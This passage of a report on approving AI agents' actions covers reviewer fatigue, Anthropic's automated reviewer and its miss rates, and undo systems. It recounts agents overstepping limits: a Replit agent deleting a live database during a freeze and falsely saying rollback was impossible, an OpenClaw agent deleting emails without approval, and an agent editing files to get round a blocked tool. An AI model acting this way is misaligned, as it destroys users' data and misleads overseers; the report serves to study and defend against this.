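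Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a human. The table combines the two sets of decisions. The 137 and 110 were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
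| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check on the automated reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands. The testers blocked just 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

The testers also did worse as sessions got longer, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer had to assume a fatigue curve, and the testers' two rates are the closest thing to a measured one.

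Each tester met only one planted command, so the results compare people who met it early with people who met it late, and don't trace any one person's decline. If the late group included more fast clickers, who get through 50 prompts sooner, some of the drop reflects that difference between the groups rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the command at random.

Five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command even before fatigue had much time to build up, which suggests that many already had the habit of approving when they started.

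### Habit and rarity

Habituation means that people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Each time a user clicks "approve" on a harmless prompt, the click is rewarded because the work continues and nothing bad happens. After enough of these prompts, the user clicks in response to the familiar box, regardless of the text in it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell as evidence that people accept a consent dialog by rule of thumb when it resembles familiar boilerplate. Claude Code showed a dangerous command in the same box, with the same buttons, as the harmless commands before it.

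In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 47.7% said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment's catch rate of 13.6%. The survey and the experiment involved different people, though, and a careful reader can still misjudge a command.

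Dangerous requests are also rare, so users must read many harmless prompts to catch one. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and reading each prompt properly takes eight seconds, a user spends almost four and a half hours reading for each dangerous command that turns up. If the user catches 80% of them, that rises to about five and a half hours for each one stopped. That is too much time to spend protecting a hobby project with a backup but well worth it for a company's customer database, and the prompt looks the same in both cases.

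Someone who reads thousands of prompts and finds nothing wrong also gets no sign that the reading was worthwhile. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when there was only one in a whole session. People caught a much larger share in studies where bad requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, half the requests broke the user's instructions, and participants who had an ordinary prompt stopped 45% of those. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), seven of an assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those.

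These experiments also differed in their participants, their tasks and which requests they counted as bad. One of the actions in Yan's study was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were willing to allow. None of the three experiments varied how rare the bad requests were, so rarity is a likely but unproven cause of the gap.

Asking less often should help if frequent prompts wear people out, but people may not give the remaining prompts more attention. Yan partly tested this with people who don't work in software. For 44 of them, a model let eight routine actions run and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 34 people who answered all 18 prompts. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

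A third group of 35 people wrote rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompts came. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions, against 40% among people who decided on each action individually. Yan's data don't show why, and the assignment to this group wasn't fully random, but the results give little support to the idea that people will enforce limits better because they set them themselves.

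### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic calls the alternative "auto mode". It appeared in March 2026 as an option and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. Anthropic describes the checks in this order:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules, such as the one for Python.
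2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers usually keep earlier versions and can inspect or restore them.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The filter gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same evidence again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
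5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the manual permission prompts resume. If there is no user to ask, the session ends.

The automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent could justify a bad action by claiming that the user had approved it earlier. The reviewer also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, so if the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

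The user's request limits what the agent may do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete a batch of them from the shared server. The automated reviewer should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the employee wanted.

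| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower judgement | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower judgement removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also allows about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the filter had flagged. An agent that takes 500 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked about twice, and each time it would usually try again without interrupting the user. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

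In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared code's history. An attentive user could catch this mistake more easily than any model could, because the user knows what they meant.

### How much the comparison supports

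Anthropic commissioned the 1,053-tester study, sells the product that came out ahead and hasn't named the vendor. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong click couldn't hurt them, and they may have clicked faster than they would at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them should have slowed them down. The result is good evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but the rate could be considerably higher than 13.6% for programmers protecting their own work.

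A high block rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%. The published results don't include the number of harmless commands that the testers or the automated reviewer refused in those sessions. The 0.4% from the earlier test is reassuring, but it comes from different sessions and an earlier version.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

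These percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode runs for longer. Serious harm would then occur in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. People may also choose to approve by hand because their work is riskier. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it.

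*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test published in April, gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits, such as how much to delete. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe ones. This was partly because 37% of the actions were edits inside the project, which the automated reviewer never receives. When a command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did receive, the reviewer missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

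Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict the 17%. They deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. The two results are compatible because the planted commands in the August study were clearly dangerous, and a model is good at recognising those but does badly when the danger depends on what the user had in mind. Nobody has yet tested people on the same ambiguous tasks, so it isn't known whether they would do better.

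The developer Simon Willison wrote that he wanted "more independent confirmation" of the August announcement's claims about prompt injection (Willison, 2026). Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, object more to the secrecy of automated review than to its accuracy. They tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that users mostly had to choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they couldn't inspect. When they set a permission to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, it created an email draft without asking. It replied, when they asked why, that it had inferred permission from the request.

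Since then, automated review has spread. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Sessions still start in manual mode if they run without a user at the screen or use the set-up for US health data.

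Anthropic's safety figures cover only Claude Code. In the other apps, an agent may handle email or appointments, which have no earlier versions to restore. The model in Yan's experiment picked out all seven overreaching actions in a scripted day of such tasks, but the test was small, with only 18 actions.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its engineers had written earlier that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action. The recommendation makes sense only if people review the actions better than the testers did. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

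### What a prompt should show

People can realistically review prompts with care only if there are few of them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. Reorganising a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. They suggest letting low-risk actions run without approval and settling unclear points before the work starts, when the user is already thinking about the task. They also point out that "always allow" only widens an agent's freedom, and that just two of the 21 products let users narrow it again.

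For the prompts that remain, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes four principles:

- Repeat the user's original restriction word for word, so that nobody has to remember it.
- Show the exact action, taken from a record of what will run and not from the agent's description. If the action changes after approval, check it again.
- State the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones that matter to it.
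- Link each claim to its evidence, and show missing evidence as missing.

The researchers tested these with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Each row of the table is a separate group of 20.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
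| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts by consequence may have helped further, but the groups were so small that the further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be chance. Organising them this way made no difference when a violation depended on several steps together. Both fuller prompts also led people to refuse a few more legitimate requests.

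The fuller prompt takes twice as long to answer as the short one. At 200 prompts a day, reading the fuller version would take nearly two hours instead of just under one, and people would soon stop reading it. At five a day, it would take less than three minutes. Informative prompts are therefore practical only after an application has removed most of the routine ones.

Salerno and colleagues add two things that practitioners need: whether they can undo the action, and a way to refuse a whole approach as well as a single step. Otherwise the agent may come back with a slightly different command for the same purpose. Applied to the request about old branches, with invented details, the prompt might contain:

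| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's words | "Clean up old branches" |
| The exact action | Delete 14 branches from the team's shared server |
| The consequence | Three of them contain work that is not saved anywhere else (with links to the three) |
| Undoing it | Not possible for those three |
| Possible answers | Allow once; refuse this deletion; don't touch the shared server during this task |

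An ordinary prompt would show only the command, with its 14 branch names. A programmer could read every name and still not know that three of the branches held the only copy of someone's work. A question above the buttons, like those proposed for doctors' drafts, could make the user think before choosing.

The fuller prompt creates a new risk because the user now relies on the software that wrote the consequence line. The monitor built for *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* detected 89% of 120 test violations. When it misses one, the user sees a clear, well-organised description of the action that omits the danger. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people would notice the omission, and they say that study is a necessary next step.

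## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Some wrong actions will get past both the user and an automated reviewer. The damage then depends on how quickly someone can stop the agent and how much of its work they can reverse. Two incidents, one involving a company's database and one involving a personal inbox, show what can go wrong.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. He had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database. SaaStr lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

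The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July and posted the next day that "the rollback did work", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

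Replit already told new users in its instructions that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack points out. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on recovery, so its answer was a guess. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the answer if he had known then what he later learned.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. The model generated this explanation afterwards, so it isn't a reliable record of why the agent ran the command. According to SaaStr, the deletion was possible because the version under development and the live app shared one database.

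Lemkin had repeated his instructions many times. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, although The Register links those warnings to the agent's habit of inventing data. On 20 July he tried again to impose a freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced separate databases for development and live use, a better rollback system, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that Replit intended to compensate Lemkin.

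By late 2026, Replit's documentation stated that the agent can't modify the live database and reads it only through a read-only copy. If the agent removes a column during development, the live database changes only when the user publishes the app. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. This is much safer than a freeze, though a user who approves a change without reading the warning can still lose data.

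### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue directs research at Meta Superintelligence Labs on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

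A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation gets too long, the software shortens the older parts, which is called compaction. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that compaction removed Yue's instruction while the agent was processing a large volume of email. The agent apparently still had the task of tidying the inbox but not the condition attached to it.

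The test inbox was much smaller, so the agent would have needed less compaction, or none. Weeks of good behaviour there were therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in the real inbox.

Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone. She wrote on X that she "had to RUN" to the Mac mini that was running it. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. But the promise was just more text in the context window, and another compaction could remove it too.

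LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the agent archived some of the emails and deleted others. Archived emails are still in the account, but it isn't clear how many of the deleted ones Yue got back.

### Where to put the limit, the stop button and the backup

| | Replit | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the user relied on | Instructions to change nothing | An instruction to wait for approval |
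| What software could have enforced | No write access to the live database | Permission to read emails but not delete them |
| Chance to stop the agent | Lemkin seems to have found the loss afterwards | Yue had to reach the computer |
| Way to recover the data | A rollback, which the agent said was impossible | Unclear |

An instruction in a prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely, and it has no effect once it drops out of the context window. A permission doesn't depend on the agent's context, because another program checks it. If the email service gives the agent read-only access, the service rejects every deletion the agent attempts. The agent could still list emails to delete, and ordinary software could then delete the ones the user ticks.

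A stop button has to work from wherever the user is likely to be. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second and the user notices after 20 seconds. The agent will have deleted 50 emails if the user can stop it from a phone within another five seconds, but 160 if the user needs another minute to reach a computer. The email service could also let users withdraw the agent's access from any device, which would work even if the agent's own software had frozen.

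Some actions finish before a person can stop them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company founder lifeof_jer describes a coding agent that deleted a live database and all its volume-level backups with a single request that took nine seconds. This is the founder's own account, and he blames the companies that supplied the tools. If it is accurate, the backups offered no protection against the agent because the same request could delete them too.

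Limiting how fast an agent can act would give users more time to stop it. If Yue's email service had let the agent delete only 20 messages an hour, she would not have had to run to stop it. However, limiting the number of requests doesn't help when one request can delete everything.

Before an agent starts, users also need to know whether a backup exists. In the 2026 support thread *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, the user denseflux had no backup. Railway, the hosting company, replied that it couldn't restore data after a user's actions, including those an agent took on the user's behalf. Railway and denseflux disagreed about whether the user's plan had included backups.

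### Acting first and undoing later

If backups and limits are good enough, an agent may not need to ask before it acts. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that for many actions the agent should act first, then show the user the result and offer an undo, an approach it calls "post-facto validation". For actions that can't be undone, it proposes "damage confinement", which limits in advance how much harm the agent can do. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not let the agent access their bank account.

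Their prototype prepares an undo in different ways:

- **Files:** Git, a program that records successive versions of files, saves the folder and can restore it. The agent may work only inside that folder.
- **Databases:** the software can hold a change open until the user accepts it, which guarantees an undo but may make other users wait. Otherwise, the language model writes a command to reverse the change, and the software tests both commands on a small copy.
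- **Other online services:** the software looks up the opposite of the action in a table. If the table has no entry, the model suggests one, and the software records whether it worked. Developers can restrict the agent to actions whose opposites they have checked.

Patil and colleagues also suggest saving a local copy of each email before deleting it. That would have protected Yue's emails, provided the agent couldn't delete the copies as well.

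Finding the opposite of an action can be difficult. "Delete messages" doesn't reverse "send a message" unless the command also specifies which message and how many.

The prototype confines damage more crudely, by searching the user's request for matching words to decide which services the agent may use. If a user writes "don't touch my bank account", a simple word search could match "bank" and let the agent use the service the user wanted to protect.

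The main argument for checking afterwards is that people often find a result easier to judge than a command. Someone who can't read database commands can see that the customer list is empty. Patil and colleagues compare this with tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. They concede that it may be better to check the process for an audit report, because a wrong total can look just like a right one. They don't test any of this with users.

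### Recent systems for rolling back an agent's work

Many tasks involve several actions, and stopping halfway can be worse than finishing. If someone stops an agent after it cancels one hotel but before it books another, the traveller has nowhere to stay. Database researchers addressed this problem in 1987 with the saga pattern, in which every step has a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

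Several recent systems use this idea. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM plans the compensating actions when it sets up the task, while STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them, guided by a measure of how severe the problem is. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole task as one unit that counts as complete only if it meets set conditions. If it doesn't, the software reverses or compensates for the task's effects.

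*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its files and the rest of its environment. If it restored only the files, the agent might carry on as though its deleted edits still existed. It also keeps information from the failed attempt, so the agent has a record of what went wrong when it starts again.

Systems that can undo an agent's actions are still uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those correct only the agent's own memory, and systems that reverse an outside effect, such as a payment, were rarer still.

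### An undo can destroy someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens when somebody else makes a change between an agent's mistake and the undo. In one test, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and another person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test.

A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so here it left the file alone. A third method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both edits were on the same line, this method also left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

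They found a similar problem in Git. When an agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's from the current history and left the agent's in place.

Restoring a live database on Replit carries the same danger. By default, Replit keeps seven days of history and can restore the data to any second in that period. The restore replaces all newer data, and the user can't return to the later version. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's customer list at 2 p.m., and the shop takes 120 orders before the owner notices at 5 p.m. Restoring the database to 1:59 p.m. brings back the customer list but loses those orders, unless the owner copies them first.

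Undo also depends on details that users rarely think about. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a box with formatting.

The researchers chose small, artificial examples to probe particular weaknesses, so the tests don't show how often an undo fails in practice.

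### When undo is better than asking

An undo helps only if someone notices the error in time. Delay also makes the error harder to reverse, because people and other programs build on the wrong result.

The rule from the start of this report can show how much noticing is enough. As before, L is the loss from an error and d is the users' catch rate at a confirmation. Let n be the share of errors they notice afterwards while an undo is still possible, and u the cost of undoing one error. Asking first leaves an average loss of (1 − d) × L per error. Acting first leaves n × u + (1 − n) × L. If reading the question takes as long as looking at the result, acting first is better when:

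**n > d × L / (L − u)**

Suppose a wrong edit to a file costs $40 if it is left in place, and restoring the file costs $1 of the user's time. If users catch 20% of errors when asked to approve edits beforehand, letting the agent act first is better as long as they notice more than 20.5% of errors afterwards. When undoing is nearly free, the choice depends almost entirely on whether people are better at spotting errors in the command or in its result.

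Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked to approve them, so people reviewing results afterwards might beat that rate even if they missed most of the damage. But the experiment didn't measure how much of the damage they would have noticed. Some damage is obvious, such as an empty database, but a wrong date in one record may go unnoticed for months.

Asking first can be better when a mistake is expensive to undo. Suppose a wrong $400 ticket costs $150 to change, so catching the error before purchase saves $400 and catching it afterwards saves $250. If users catch 20% of errors when asked, they would have to catch more than 32% afterwards for undo to be the better choice. If they catch 80% when asked, they would have to catch more than 128% afterwards, which is impossible, so the agent should ask first.

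The time available matters too. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of noticing an error on each day after it happens. Replit lets customers choose how much history to keep, and their choice would have a large effect:

| History kept | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 5% |
| 1 day | 20% |
| 7 days | 79% |
| 28 days | 99.8% |

Replit offers 28 days of database history only on its more expensive plans, and a longer history costs more to store. Even with a longer history, restoring a database to its state three weeks ago removes three weeks of newer data.

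An application can make users more likely to notice unwanted changes by reporting what it changed. "Moved 212 emails to the bin, including 14 from your landlord" might prompt a user to undo the action immediately, while "Inbox tidied" gives them little reason to look further.

### Four grades of reversibility

The table sorts actions by how well someone can reverse them, with a suitable default for each.

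| Grade | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | Editing a file under version control | Act, then show the change |
| Reversible for a time | Sending an email that the application holds for an hour | Act and notify the user, or ask first if the user may not look within the hour |
| Compensable at a price | Changing a plane ticket for a fee | Ask first, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
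| Irreversible | Disclosing a secret | Never do it on its own initiative |

An agent doesn't need to ask before taking a fully reversible action, provided that it can't delete the earlier version and that undoing the action doesn't remove other people's later work. The user can review a batch of edits together afterward.

An action is often **reversible for a time** because the application has arranged it. An email is hard to take back once it is sent, but holding it for an hour gives the user time to cancel it. This delay suits a newsletter better than a time-sensitive message such as "I'm outside". An airline's free cancellation window similarly gives the buyer time to cancel a ticket.

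**Compensable** actions leave the user worse off even when the remedy works. For example, an agent may replace a wrong ticket with the right one, but the user still loses the fee. A budget lets the agent spend small amounts without asking, although someone still has to watch the total.

Irreversible actions need the most care, but prohibiting all of them would make many agents useless, because even sending an email can't be undone once somebody reads it. An assistant can reasonably ask for approval before it messages a client. Software should block it from posting a password or a patient's diagnosis in public, even if the user might click "approve". The owner can limit the harm from a leaked password by replacing it, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again.

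Waghmare and Sufi use a similar scale, with extra classes for actions that change nothing and actions that are hard to recover from. Of the 203 tools in their list that can change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and 31 fully restorable. These labels are open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of AI, 75 of 148 ratings matched the list's, and most of the rest were stricter than the list's.

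Sorting actions this way doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack. It would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. To reduce the number of requests, developers would have to make more actions reversible, for instance by saving copies or delaying messages. *Revisable by Design* argues that the share of reversible actions in a task depends on the agent's tools, so a developer can calculate that share before the agent starts.

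The grade depends on the set-up as well as the action. Lemkin and denseflux both lost a live database to an agent, but only Lemkin had a rollback that worked. Before an agent deletes or overwrites anything, the application should confirm that a usable copy exists. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the software treated an edit as irreversible and held it back when it couldn't first save a copy of the file.
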